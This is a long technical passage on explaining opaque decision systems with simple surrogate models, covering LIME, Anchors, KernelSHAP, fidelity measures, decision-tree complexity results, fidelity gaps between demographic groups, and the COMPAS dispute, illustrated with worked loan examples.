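The lender refuses the applicant with steady income, a clean record, no savings and a large debt. Suppose it discloses only its yes-or-no decisions. An investigator queries all 32 profiles, sets D² to the number of answers that differ from the applicant's, and fits the weighted linear model without a size limit. Positive coefficients count towards approval.

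| Applicant's answer | Weight at σ = 0.5 | Weight at σ = 1.68 |
|---|---|---|
| No savings | −0.95 | −0.30 |
| Large debt | −0.95 | −0.30 |
| Steady income | +0.04 | +0.45 |
| Clean record | +0.03 | +0.28 |
| Applied online or not | 0 | 0 |

With the narrow kernel, the explanation clearly shows that the applicant needs savings or less debt. The wider kernel gives the most weight to steady income because it includes many profiles without one, all of which the lender refuses. If that explanation could include only one fact, the applicant would learn that a steady income helps, but not why the lender refused.

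The wider setting is ¾√n for n = 5 inputs. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu give this formula as LIME's default in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, but they consider it too wide to be truly local.

### Anchors: a rule with a stated reach

A reader of a LIME explanation can't tell which other inputs it applies to. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin noticed this in a model that judges the sentiment of film reviews. LIME gave "not" a positive weight in "This movie is not bad", and a reader who assumed the same of "not good" would be wrong. Their answer, *Anchors* (2018), replaces LIME's linear model with a rule that is sufficient for the prediction. For example, if a review contains both "not" and "bad", the sentiment model will almost always call it positive, whatever the other words are.

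A rule A is an anchor for the case *x* if *x* satisfies it and

Pr[ f(z) = f(x) ] ≥ τ, with z drawn from D(· | A),

where D(· | A) is the distribution of altered copies that satisfy the rule. The probability on the left is the rule's *precision*, and Ribeiro and colleagues set the threshold τ at 0.95. A rule's *coverage* is the share of all altered copies that satisfy it. Among rules that are precise enough, the program prefers the one with the widest coverage. It starts from an empty rule, adds one condition at a time, keeps the ten most promising candidates at each stage, and spends its queries on those that are hardest to tell apart. It accepts a rule once the evidence for its precision reaches a set level of confidence.

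For the refused applicant, the anchor is "no savings and a large debt". Nobody with both can score more than 6, so the anchor's precision is 1. It covers a quarter of all profiles if they are equally common. Either condition alone has a precision of only 0.875.

One of the models they explained predicted which loans on the website Lending Club would go bad. A credit score of 649 or lower was enough to anchor a "bad loan" prediction. An anchor for "good loan" combined a score between 649 and 699 with a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000.

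Ribeiro and colleagues then had a program apply explanations to unseen cases, using three data sets and three models for each. Anchors gave the right prediction for 93 to 100 percent of the cases they covered. LIME explanations, applied to every case however distant, were right for 66 to 81 percent. This is a harsh test for LIME, because its explanations are meant only for cases close to the one explained. When the program used only LIME predictions above a confidence threshold, set to match the anchors' precision, LIME covered more cases than anchors in five of the nine comparisons. But setting that threshold required the test answers, which a real user would not have.

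An anchor with high precision can have very little coverage. On average, each anchor covered between 1 and 29 percent of the test cases, depending on the data and model. Near a decision boundary, almost any change can reverse the model's answer, so the anchor has to set conditions on nearly every feature. One model gave a man a 57 percent chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction set conditions on nine of the twelve facts recorded about him. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a linear explanation may be more useful in such cases.

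### KernelSHAP: the same fit with different weights

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. To apply them to a prediction, imagine revealing the inputs one at a time and recording how much each one moves the expected output. An input's Shapley value is its average effect over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that a weighted linear regression gives the same numbers, and called the resulting method KernelSHAP. It is LIME with the complexity penalty set to zero and the weights changed to

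π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

where M is the number of parts, *s* is how many of them are switched on in the copy, and C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose *s* parts out of M.

With five parts, a copy that keeps four has a weight of 0.2, and so does a copy that keeps only one. A copy that keeps two or three has a weight of 0.067. The weight is infinite when a copy keeps all the parts or none, which forces the surrogate to match the target exactly at the case itself and at the baseline. KernelSHAP is therefore "local" in a different sense from LIME. It explains the difference between the baseline output and the output for this case, using copies that range from one to the other.

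Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive contributions with three properties. The contributions add up to the output, an absent part contributes nothing, and a part's contribution never falls when the model changes so that the part's effect stays the same or grows. With its usual settings, LIME can violate the first and third properties.

Even with these guarantees, the numbers are hard to act on. Suppose the lender discloses its scores, and all profiles are equally common. The average score is 5 and the refused applicant's is 6. The Shapley values are +3 for steady income, +2 for the clean record, −2 for having no savings and −2 for the debt, which add up to the 1-point difference. Having savings would add 4 points and win approval, but the applicant might conclude from the −2 that it would add only 2, giving 8, which is still a refusal. The value is only −2 because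 it compares the applicant with an average in which half of all applicants have savings.

### The neighbourhood can reverse the answer

Suppose a score depends on a single input through f(x) = x³ − 3x, and the case to explain is at x = 0. An investigator draws points uniformly between −h and h, queries the system and fits a straight line. With enough points, the slope is the average of x·f(x) divided by the average of x²:

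slope = (h⁴/5 − h²) / (h²/3) = 3h²/5 − 3

| h | Slope | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 0.99 |
| 2.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +2.4 | 0.51 |
| 10 | +57 | 0.83 |

The same person would learn that raising *x* lowers the score if the investigator chose h = 1, but raises it if the investigator chose h = 3. Each line gives the right direction for a change of size h, since raising *x* by 1 takes the score from 0 to −2 and raising it by 3 takes the score to 18. Before choosing h, the investigator therefore needs to know how far this person could realistically change *x*. R² is only a partial guide to that choice, because it is low at h = 3, where the line fits poorly, but rises again at h = 10, where the slope describes almost nothing about the area around zero.

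Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved that this problem is general. They first showed that eight popular methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, all fit a linear model to the target system and differ only in the neighbourhood and the measure of error. Their "no free lunch" theorem applies to any family G of simple models. Let *d* be the smallest worst-case error that any model in G can achieve over the whole input space. However well a surrogate from G fits one neighbourhood, its worst-case error in some other neighbourhood is at least *d*. They proved this by finding an input where the surrogate is that far off and building a neighbourhood that contains it.

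The theorem is about the worst case, and the bad neighbourhood may contain only inputs that nobody cares about. It also rules nothing out when the target is in G, because *d* is then zero. Once someone specifies the neighbourhood and the error measure, there is a best surrogate for that choice, though the theorem rules out one that is best for every neighbourhood at once.

Han and colleagues also saw the effect in practice. They explained a neural network that predicts life expectancy from national statistics, then changed the inputs that each method had ranked as unimportant. If the ranking is good, this should leave the prediction almost unchanged. LIME and KernelSHAP were among the best methods when the researchers replaced those inputs with zero. When they added a little random noise instead, two methods based on the network's gradients did better. Which method performs best therefore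 depends partly on the test a researcher chooses.

### Different runs, different explanations

LIME chooses its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same case can produce different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the distance weights to make LIME fairly robust to this randomness. But *Green LIME* (2025) lists instability as the most frequent criticism of the method, and notes that with some kernel widths two runs can give contradictory explanations.

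A narrower kernel tends to make the explanation less stable. At σ = 0.25, a copy at distance 1 from the case has a weight of about one ten-millionth, so only the few copies that land very close to the case affect the fit. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a cause of LIME's instability. An investigator who narrows the kernel to make the explanation more local therefore needs more queries to keep it stable.

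Researchers measure stability by repeating the explanation and comparing the results. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) uses the average rank correlation between pairs of runs, which is 1 if every run ranks the parts of the image in the same order. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) runs LIME ten times on the same case with different random seeds and measures how much the coefficients vary. It also reports that LIME did not work well for a neural network that predicts energy use, because the effect of building type was strongly non-linear.

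Stability is easy to achieve without making an explanation better. Fixing the random seed gives the same result every time, but that result may still be bad. In the cubic example, both lines would be stable with enough points, but they would still have opposite slopes.

### Inputs that no real case would have

Altered copies can also be unlike anything the target system was built to handle. Reversing one answer at a time can break the relationships between inputs, as TREPAN's artificial cases sometimes do, and greying out parts of a photograph produces an image unlike a real photograph. The system still returns an output for these inputs, and that output influences the surrogate as much as any other with the same weight. KernelSHAP has a similar weakness when it saves computation by filling in missing inputs as if they were independent of the ones it keeps.

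In *Anchors*, Ribeiro and colleagues set out to explain why an image network recognised a beagle. They kept parts of the dog and pasted another picture over the rest. The network still identified a beagle with over 90 percent confidence when the dog's parts appeared underwater or on a human body, which shows that it doesn't need legs to recognise one. But the paper describes these images as "quite unrealistic", and a rule that holds for them may not reveal much about how the network classifies ordinary photographs.

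They were more careful with other kinds of data. For text, their program replaces words with similar words of the same grammatical type. For tables, it fixes the inputs named in the rule and copies all the others together from a real record, which preserves the links among the copied values. *Context-Adaptive Inference* concludes that local surrogates are most reliable when the altered copies stay close to real data and the target system is nearly linear in the neighbourhood. It recommends publishing any explanation with its local R², its variation between seeds and the definition of the neighbourhood.

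### Repairs and how much they gain

*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) sorts LIME's problems into locality, fidelity, stability and efficiency, and warns that fixing one can worsen another. Some repairs remove the randomness. DLIME, for example, replaces the random copies with clusters of training records, so it always gives the same explanation. However, an investigator outside the firm may not have those records.

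If a case is far from the decision boundary, nearly all its neighbours get the same answer, and a line fitted to them can point in almost any direction. Khadka and colleagues address this with ABLE, a method that starts from points near the case, pushes each one just far enough to change the target's answer, and then pushes it back until the answer returns. This gives pairs of points on either side of the nearest stretch of boundary, and a linear classifier fitted to those pairs becomes the explanation. ABLE had the highest fidelity on 16 of 18 neural networks and ranked best for stability on 12, with ties on 4. However, they tested four versions of ABLE, which gave it more chances to come first than any single rival. Some versions also use the network's gradients, which an outsider usually can't see.

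In other recent work, Shrestha and colleagues replace the straight line with a *spline*, a model made of straight pieces that can bend where they join. They also draw their copies directly from the neighbourhood, instead of drawing them widely and weighting them afterwards. In the cubic example, a spline with bends near −1 and 1 would show the score falling in the middle and rising on both sides, so the choice between h = 1 and h = 3 would matter much less.

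Across five data sets, three kinds of model and six kernel widths, the spline's error was on average 64.8 percent lower than LIME's. But LEMON, an earlier method that uses the same sampling with an ordinary linear surrogate, already had an error 47 percent below LIME's, so a large part of the improvement came from better sampling. The spline's average error was 32 percent lower than LEMON's. For a random forest predicting diabetes, with a kernel width of 0.1, the errors were 0.072 for LIME, 0.036 for LEMON and 0.009 for the spline. The gains were often much smaller for neural networks, and LEMON did better in two of the comparisons.

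Those results also show how badly LIME can fit at its default width. Its typical error was 0.985 for a neural network that classified breast tumours. The network's predictions are probabilities between 0 and 1, so a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.5.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, use a decision tree with softened splits, which they then adjust as one would train a neural network. They report consistently higher fidelity than LIME's usual surrogates on several data sets, but the method takes more computation. These more flexible surrogates are also harder to read. A linear explanation has one number for each input, while a spline can have several pieces for each input and further terms for combinations of inputs.

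Most of these comparisons average fidelity over many cases, which can hide who gets poor explanations. Edwards and Veale suspected that people who ask for an explanation are more likely than others to have unusual records, and that simplifying a model discards unusual cases first. They knew of no empirical research on whether surrogates fail these people more often. Finding out would require measuring fidelity separately for people who challenge their decisions.

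## How closely can a simple model match a complex one?

Suppose a lender's model decides on 1,000 applicants and rejects 50 of them. An investigator's surrogate disagrees with it about 40 people, which gives a fidelity of 96 percent. Whether that is good depends on who the 40 are. If 30 of them are among the rejected, the decisions compare like this:

| | Lender rejects | Lender approves |
|---|---|---|
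| Surrogate rejects | 20 | 10 |
| Surrogate approves | 30 | 940 |

The surrogate reproduces only 20 of the 50 rejections, or 40 percent. It cannot help explain the other 30, because it would have approved those people. A surrogate that approved everybody would have a fidelity of 95 percent, one point lower, and would explain no rejections.

The problem is visible in other scores. The F1 score for rejections, which is lowered by both the 30 that the surrogate misses and the 10 that it adds, is only 0.50. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement expected by chance. The lender rejects 5 percent of applicants and the surrogate rejects 3 percent, so if both picked people at random at those rates, they would still agree on 92.3 percent. They actually agree on 96 percent, which is 3.7 of the 7.7 points available above chance, so kappa is 0.48.

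The figure for rejections is also much less certain than the overall one. With 1,000 test cases, the margin of error on the overall fidelity is about 1 point either way. The 40 percent figure is based on 50 people, so its margin is about 14 points. An investigator can narrow that margin by running the algorithm on more applicants who resemble the rejected ones.

### What fidelity implies about accuracy

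If a system gives yes-or-no answers and is right 90 percent of the time, a surrogate with 92 percent fidelity could be right anywhere from 82 to 98 percent of the time. Out of 100 cases, the two models disagree on 8, and since there are only two possible answers, exactly one model is right in each. If the target system is right in all 8, the surrogate loses 8 correct answers and ends up with 82. If the target is wrong in all 8, the surrogate corrects 8 of its 10 mistakes and ends up with 98. In general,

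acc(f) − (1 − F) ≤ acc(g) ≤ acc(f) + (1 − F),

where acc is accuracy, *f* is the target system, *g* is the surrogate and F is the fidelity.

This range is often too wide to settle a practical choice. In one example from *ReasonX*, a surrogate tree with three levels of questions had 92.1 percent fidelity to an ensemble of trees that was 85.1 percent accurate. A tree trained directly on the true outcomes was 80.2 percent accurate. From these figures, the surrogate's accuracy could be anything between 77.2 and 93.0 percent, so only a test against the true outcomes would show whether it is better or worse than the directly trained tree.

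A simple model that closely copies an inaccurate one will also be inaccurate. In *CGXPLAIN*, Hemker, Shams and Jamnik (2023) extracted rules from a neural network trained on FICO's credit data. The rules had very high fidelity but fairly low accuracy, because the network did badly on the task.

A surrogate that closely matches a model's numerical outputs can also be much less accurate than the model at predicting real outcomes. Eshbaugh fitted a linear surrogate to a network that predicts medical insurance costs, and it reproduced 92 percent of the variation in the network's predictions. Measured against the real costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, a linear model trained on those costs had 0.78, and the surrogate had 0.67.

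### When the population changes

The one-rule copy of the lender's model has a fidelity of 1 for applicants without steady income and 0.75 for those with it. If *w* is the share of applicants with steady income, its overall fidelity is

F = 0.75·w + 1·(1 − w)

If the lender starts advertising to salaried employees and *w* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, F falls from 0.875 to 0.775. A reader who has the fidelity for each group, and not just the overall score, can redo this calculation for a new population, as long as the mix of people within each group stays the same.

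A small change in the population can lower the average only slightly. If a new kind of applicant makes up 10 percent of the total and the rest stay as they were, F can fall by at most 10 points. But the surrogate could still be wrong about every new applicant.

Eshbaugh tested how closely a linear surrogate matched a network that predicts house prices in California, both inside and outside the range of incomes the network learned from. The network learned only from the middle 80 percent of the income range. Within that range, the surrogate's fidelity, measured as R², was about 0.65, but it fell to 0.29 for the tenth of homes with the lowest incomes.

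For the tenth with the highest incomes, fidelity stayed at about 0.65, but the network's typical error rose from 0.52 to 0.93. The surrogate's error rose only from 0.72 to 0.84, so it became more accurate than the network. Fidelity can therefore stay steady even when the target system has become much less accurate.

### How size limits fidelity

Some systems cannot be copied faithfully by a small model of a given kind. One example is the *parity* function on ten yes-or-no inputs, which answers yes if an odd number of them are yes. Changing any one input reverses the answer.

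If a path through a surrogate tree leaves out one of the ten questions, every input that reaches its leaf has a partner there that differs only in the answer to that question. The target gives the two inputs opposite outputs, but the leaf gives them the same one, so it is right for exactly half of the inputs that reach it. A tree with fewer than ten questions on every path therefore matches the target exactly half the time when all inputs are equally common. This is true even of a tree with nine questions on every path, which has 512 leaves. An exact copy needs all ten questions on every path, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves.

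Parity is hard to copy with a small tree, but a two-state automaton copies it exactly for any number of inputs. Even if no small tree copies a model faithfully, another kind of surrogate might.

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, studied how deep a tree has to be as the required fidelity rises. They proved that only three outcomes are possible when the tree's questions come from a simple enough family. A target that says yes to every point inside a circle can illustrate all three:

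- **No tree is good enough.** If the tree can ask only how high up a point is, it cannot tell apart two points at the same height, one inside the circle and one outside.
- **Some tree is always good enough, but its size has no limit.** If the tree can ask which side of any straight line a point is on, it can get as close to the circle as required. But it needs more and more lines as the data crowd closer to the circle's edge.
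- **One fixed depth is always enough.** If no data fall in a thin ring just outside the circle, a polygon fits inside that ring, and a tree that tests the polygon's sides copies the target exactly.

The theorem rules out intermediate cases, such as a target for which the required tree depth grows steadily with the required fidelity, at a rate that holds for all data. But a tree of fixed depth can still be far too large for a person to read. Parity belongs to the third group because a tree of depth ten copies it exactly on any data.

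Most real systems are easier to copy than parity, but they vary widely. In *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022) used one standard procedure to copy neural networks as decision trees on 25 public data sets. Fidelity averaged 88 percent and ranged from 72 percent on sonar readings to 98 percent on surgery patients. The trees for the surgery patients averaged about 6 in size, while those for a German credit data set averaged about 149 and reached a fidelity of only 82 percent. The size of tree needed depends on what the network learned. Very high fidelity from a tiny tree may also mean that the network gives nearly every case the same answer.

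The last gains in fidelity can make the simple model much more complex. Hemker and colleagues note that some methods produce thousands of rules because they optimize only for matching the network. On one data set, the older rule-learning program RIPPER was slightly more faithful than their own method but used about twenty times as many rules.

### Why small faithful trees are hard to find

Even if a small faithful surrogate exists, finding it may take too long. Zhou describes an early result by Golea (1996) that, in many cases, extracting rules from a trained network and learning rules directly from data are both NP-hard.

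That left open whether queries, which let an investigator choose which inputs to test, could make the task easier for trees. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, proved that queries don't make it easy in general. In their setting, some tree with *s* leaves matches the target exactly, and the investigator can both query the target and draw random cases from the distribution D. Even so, for some fixed ε above zero, it is NP-hard to find a tree with *s* leaves that disagrees with the target on at most a fraction ε of cases.

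Their proof starts from another hard problem, which is to find the smallest group of points that touches every line in a drawing where lines join some of the points. Koch and colleagues turn each such drawing into a target system with one yes-or-no input per point. The target outputs yes only when exactly two inputs are yes and a line joins those two points. A tree can first check the inputs for a group of points that touches every line. If all of those inputs are no, the target's output must be no. A smaller group gives a smaller tree. After further work to make the sizes match closely enough, they show that a fast program for finding the smallest tree would also solve the problem about points and lines.

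More recently, Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024) proved in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* that the task stays NP-hard even if the tree may be a hundred times as large as necessary, or any other fixed multiple. The best general method for finding a larger tree dates from 1989. It takes about *n* to the power log *s* steps, where *n* is the number of inputs and *s* is the size of the smallest possible tree, and the tree it produces can have about that many nodes.

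These results concern computing time, and they would still apply if the investigator could see inside the target. Koch and colleagues show that the problem remains NP-hard even when the program receives the full target as a tree, along with the distribution D.

The theorems cover the worst case, and their proofs use targets built to be difficult, so they don't show that surrogates fail in practice. If all inputs are equally common, a 2022 algorithm by Blanc and colleagues finds the tree in nearly polynomial time. The theorems also leave ε unspecified, and it may be much smaller than the few percent of disagreement an investigator would accept. In the newer theorem, ε depends on how much larger the tree may be.

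Exact solvers also handle many NP-hard problems of useful size. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* reports that leading solvers for one broad class of such problems have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware.

If a program such as TREPAN produces a tree that matches the complex model poorly, a better tree of the same size may still exist. A solver that could rule this out may not finish if the problem is large.

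### Who gets the least faithful explanations

Edwards and Veale suspected that surrogates would work poorly for people with unusual records, who are the most likely to ask for an explanation. Researchers have since compared fidelity across groups of people, but mostly groups defined by sex and race.

*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested LIME, additive models and small decision trees on four data sets. The table gives the average difference in fidelity between groups, in percentage points, when the target was a neural network.

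| Prediction and groups | LIME | Additive model | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, by sex | 20.6 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Passing the bar exam, by race | 12.2 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care, by sex | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending, by race | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

The gaps for some groups are larger than the averages. On the bar exam data, which covered five racial groups, LIME's fidelity for the worst-served group was 21.4 points below its overall fidelity. When the model being copied was a logistic regression, which is much simpler, no average difference in fidelity was larger than 4.5 points.

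Fidelity was not always lowest for the minority group. In the income data, LIME's fidelity for one sex was 20.6 points lower than for the other but only 6.9 points below the overall figure, so the sex with lower fidelity must have made up about two-thirds of the data. In this data set, that group is men. A likely reason is that the network predicted high incomes for few women. A surrogate that nearly always predicts a low income would then copy it well for women, just as a surrogate that approves everyone copies most of the lender's decisions. High fidelity for a group can therefore mean that the target system treats almost everyone in it alike.

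The size of the gap depends on the measure too. Balagopalan and colleagues also used AUROC, which measures how well the surrogate's ranking of people fits the target's answers. By AUROC, LIME's gap between the sexes in the income data shrank to 3.0 points. But for a tree copying a logistic regression on the intensive care data, the gap rose from 1.2 points under plain agreement to 8.1.

A surrogate with equal fidelity for two groups can still be unsafe for checking discrimination. Suppose a lender approves 70 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women. For the men, the surrogate reverses three approvals and three refusals, so it still approves 70. For the women, it reverses six refusals, so it approves 66. Its fidelity is 94 percent for both groups, but its approval rates differ by 4 points, while the lender's differ by 10. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that, in general, a surrogate misstates the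 gap by exactly the difference between its average errors for the two groups, counting wrong approvals as positive and wrong refusals as negative.

The researchers also tried to reduce the differences in fidelity between groups. One method trains LIME's linear model twice, giving more weight the second time to the cases it first got wrong. This narrowed the gaps for neural networks on three of the four data sets, but not on the reoffending data. For trees, they trained on equal numbers of cases from each group. That made little difference on most data sets, and it greatly widened the gap with a logistic regression on the intensive care data. Having few cases from some groups therefore does not seem to explain the problem alone.

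Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues looked for causes of the fidelity gap in the data behind the target system (*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, 2024). They simulated two groups and changed one condition at a time. For example, they removed people with low values of one input from the disadvantaged group's training data but kept them in the test data. LIME's fidelity gap grew as the training data became less representative. It also grew when an input affected the outcome differently in the two groups, and when the target system lacked an input that mattered. These effects were stronger for neural networks than for linear models. An investigator who adjusts only the surrogate may therefore be trying to fix a problem that began with the lender's data.

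*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) tests explanations of text using pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words, such as "he" and "she". This removes most other differences between the groups, which surveys of real people can't do. The paper also considers more than faithfulness, since one group's explanations could be harder to understand or more easily changed by small edits to the text.

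*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that linear surrogates are systematically less faithful for minority groups near complicated decision boundaries, and that no method limited to queries can fix this. The evidence is more mixed. In the income data, a majority group had the less faithful explanations, and for some kinds of target system, an investigator can completely remove the disagreements between surrogate and target using only queries.

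None of these studies measured fidelity for people who had asked for an explanation. Sex and race are also poor proxies for being unusual, since a surrogate may be just as inaccurate for a white man with a strange credit history. Edwards and Veale's question is still open, although the studies show that surrogates' errors are not spread evenly.

### Exact copies

A surrogate that never disagrees with its target has the same fidelity for everyone. Vidal and Schiffer's method, *born-again tree ensembles*, builds such a surrogate for a random forest as a single tree.

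Each tree in a forest compares inputs with fixed thresholds, such as an income of $30,000. Dividing the space of possible inputs along every threshold in the forest produces cells, and the forest has the same output throughout each cell. A program can then find the smallest single tree that matches the forest everywhere by working up from single cells to larger blocks until it covers the whole space. If the forest has the same output throughout a block, the tree needs no split there. Otherwise, the program tries every way of cutting the block in two, looks up the smallest tree it has already found for each part, and keeps the cut that gives the fewest total splits.

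The smallest single tree that copies a model exactly may still be too big to read. Suppose a forest of three trees decides by majority vote, and each tree checks one thing about an applicant, either a clean record, savings, or freedom from large debts. An ordinary single tree that gives the same answers needs 6 leaves. For a forest of 11 such trees with 11 different questions, it needs 924, even though the sentence "approve if at least six of the eleven answers are favourable" describes the same forest.

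Bressan and colleagues note that Vidal and Schiffer also proved upper limits on how large the single tree can get. Those limits help with planning the computation, but they don't make the tree readable. An investigator who needs a short explanation of a large forest will usually have to accept a smaller tree that doesn't match the forest exactly, and find out where the two differ.

### Fidelity estimates for each leaf

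A surrogate tree's training cases provide a rough estimate of its fidelity. If the target gave the same answer for 19 of the 20 training cases in a leaf, the leaf's fidelity appears to be 95 percent. But the program that built the tree chose its questions to separate those same cases, so the estimate is usually too high. Johansson and colleagues found that such estimates were too high by an average of 6 percentage points across their 25 data sets, and by 19 points for the sonar data.

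They solve this by holding back a third of the training cases and using them to correct the tree's estimates, with a technique called *Venn-Abers prediction*. The program sorts the held-back cases by the tree's estimate of how likely the target is to output yes. It then fits a curve that never falls, which converts these estimates into the observed share of yes outputs. For a new case, it fits the curve twice with that case included, once with the output set to yes and once with it set to no. The two resulting estimates for the case are the ends of an interval. The interval is narrow if many held-back cases had similar estimates, because one extra output then hardly changes the curve, and wide if few did.

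On average, the intervals ran from 86.5 to 90.5 percent, and the measured fidelity was 88.2 percent. The measured fidelity fell within the average interval on all 25 data sets. Trees that used all the training data averaged 88.3 percent fidelity, so holding back cases barely lowered it.

Johansson and colleagues also applied the method to a network that predicts whether a molecule blocks a liver enzyme. A drug that blocks this enzyme can slow the breakdown of other drugs and let harmful substances build up in the body. The network had more than 91,000 adjustable numbers and was 76.4 percent accurate. For molecules with a low logP, a measure related to how easily they dissolve in water, the surrogate tree predicted no blocking, with a fidelity between 96 and 100 percent. A chemist can check that rule against existing knowledge. For another group of molecules, the fidelity interval was 45 to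 66 percent, and the researchers labelled the leaf "Indecisive". The network's predictions for those molecules may still be right, but this tree can't explain them.

An interval of this kind estimates fidelity for cases like the held-back ones, and it may no longer hold if the population changes. It also averages over everyone in the leaf, so a leaf with 95 percent fidelity could still disagree with the complex model about every member of a small group within it. Detecting this requires testing that group separately.

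### Surrogates that decline to answer

An investigator can use these estimates to decide when the surrogate should give no explanation. If the investigator requires a fidelity of at least 0.9 from the one-rule copy of the lender's model, only the leaf for applicants without steady income qualifies. The surrogate then explains half of all profiles, and all of its explanations match the lender's decisions. Users need to know both the fidelity and the share of profiles explained, because an investigator can raise fidelity by explaining fewer cases.

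*Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) builds this choice into the decision system. A small tree decides the simple cases and passes the others to an opaque model. The tree also determines which cases to pass on, so a reader can see why a case counted as complicated. When the tree decides a case, its explanation can't be unfaithful, because the tree made the decision. However, only the firm that runs the system can make this change, not an outside investigator.

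If the lender adopted such a system, the tree might refuse applicants without steady income and pass everyone else to the points model. An applicant with steady income, a clean record, no savings and a large debt would still get an opaque decision, but they would at least know that the tree gives no simple reason for it, instead of receiving a wrong one. The tree is likely to pass people with unusual records to the points model too, so the applicants Edwards and Veale worried about could still get no explanation.

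## Does matching the outputs explain the system?

Suppose a lender approves everyone who has a permanent job and refuses everyone else. An outside investigator has no record of people's jobs but does know who has a workplace pension, and copies the lender with the rule "approve anyone with a workplace pension". Among 1,000 applicants, jobs and pensions overlap like this:

| | Pension | No pension |
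|---|---|---|
| Permanent job | 500 | 12 |
| No permanent job | 8 | 480 |

The surrogate matches the lender's decision for 980 of 1,000 people, so its fidelity is 98 percent. But the lender's system doesn't use pension information. If a refused applicant joins a pension scheme and nothing else changes, the surrogate's output switches to approval, while the lender's decision is still a refusal.

The surrogate therefore matches the lender's decisions for 980 people but gives the wrong reason for all of them. The match would also break down if a new law put every applicant into a pension scheme. The surrogate would then approve all 1,000 while the lender still approved 512, and fidelity would fall to 51.2 percent.

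"The same reasons" can mean that two models depend on the same inputs in the same way, or that they follow the same steps. The three rules and the points table in the earlier loan example agree on all 32 possible profiles, so changing an applicant's answer always has the same effect on both, but one checks conditions and the other adds up points. A refused applicant mostly needs to know which inputs matter. An engineer repairing the system also needs to know the steps, but queries can't distinguish two calculations that always give the same output.

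### Queries that separate two inputs

An investigator who can query the lender's system, and who suspects that jobs matter, can quickly show that the system doesn't follow the pension rule. The system approves a made-up applicant with a permanent job and no pension, and it refuses one with a pension and no permanent job. Either result is enough to rule out the surrogate as an explanation of the system. If the investigator makes up many applicants, setting job and pension independently and with even odds, the surrogate's fidelity falls from 98 percent to 50 percent.

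The table already has the same evidence in its 20 mismatched people, since a rule about jobs would be right about everyone in this group, where the pension rule is always wrong. If the investigator's records had included jobs, an ordinary fitting program would have chosen the rule about jobs. A surrogate is most likely to use the wrong input when the right one is missing from the data or when the two rarely differ there.

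Changing one input at a time can also mislead. Suppose the lender accepts either a permanent job or a pension. If an applicant has both, removing either one alone doesn't change the decision, so the investigator might conclude that neither matters. Only a query that removes both reveals the dependence. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, give the example of someone who believes a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings, and who would call it a spider only after learning that it has eight legs and no wings. A linear surrogate has one weight for legs and one for wings, and no pair of weights describes that belief correctly.

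Some combinations of inputs cannot occur. COMPAS, a scoring system that American courts use to predict reoffending, takes both a defendant's current age and their age at first arrest, and no 25-year-old was first arrested at 40. Scoring such a made-up person would give evidence about the formula, but not about how the system treats real people. If two inputs always vary together in real life, a surrogate that uses the wrong one still predicts every real decision. Its mistake matters only to someone who wants to know how the system works or expects that relationship to change.

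Often the investigator can't query the system and has only a file of past decisions. Researchers who studied COMPAS from outside were in this position.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS belongs to Northpointe, now trading as equivant. It gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, based partly on a questionnaire, and the formula is a trade secret. The news organisation ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request, matched them to criminal records, and published its investigation in 2016.

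ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants. The regression predicts whether a defendant received a medium or high score (5 or above). Its inputs are race, sex, number of prior offences, type of charge, age group, and whether the defendant was arrested again within two years. The coefficient for being Black was 0.477 and statistically significant. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score after adjusting for the other factors, and wrote that its test had "isolated the effect of race".

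The 45 percent figure is for men aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, a felony charge and no later arrest. According to the regression, such a man had a 17.9 percent chance of a higher score if he was white and a 25.9 percent chance if he was Black. With five prior offences instead of none, the chances would be 45.5 and 57.3 percent, so the Black defendant would be 26 percent more likely to get a higher score.

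Rudin, Wang and Coker repeated the regression in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020) and also found a large coefficient for race, but they argued that the coefficient did not show how COMPAS works.

One was age, which ProPublica had sorted into three groups: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. Rudin and colleagues estimated that COMPAS scores fall steadily with age inside those groups. By their estimate, a 26-year-old gets about 0.8 points more than a 45-year-old with the same history, on the raw score that COMPAS later converts to the 1-to-10 scale. ProPublica's regression treats the two as the same age. Black defendants in the data also tended to be younger than white defendants, so a difference due to age could appear in the regression as an effect of race.

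Their other reason was that an accurate model that uses race does not prove that COMPAS uses race. Race was correlated with age and criminal history in these data, just as pensions were correlated with jobs in the lender's data.

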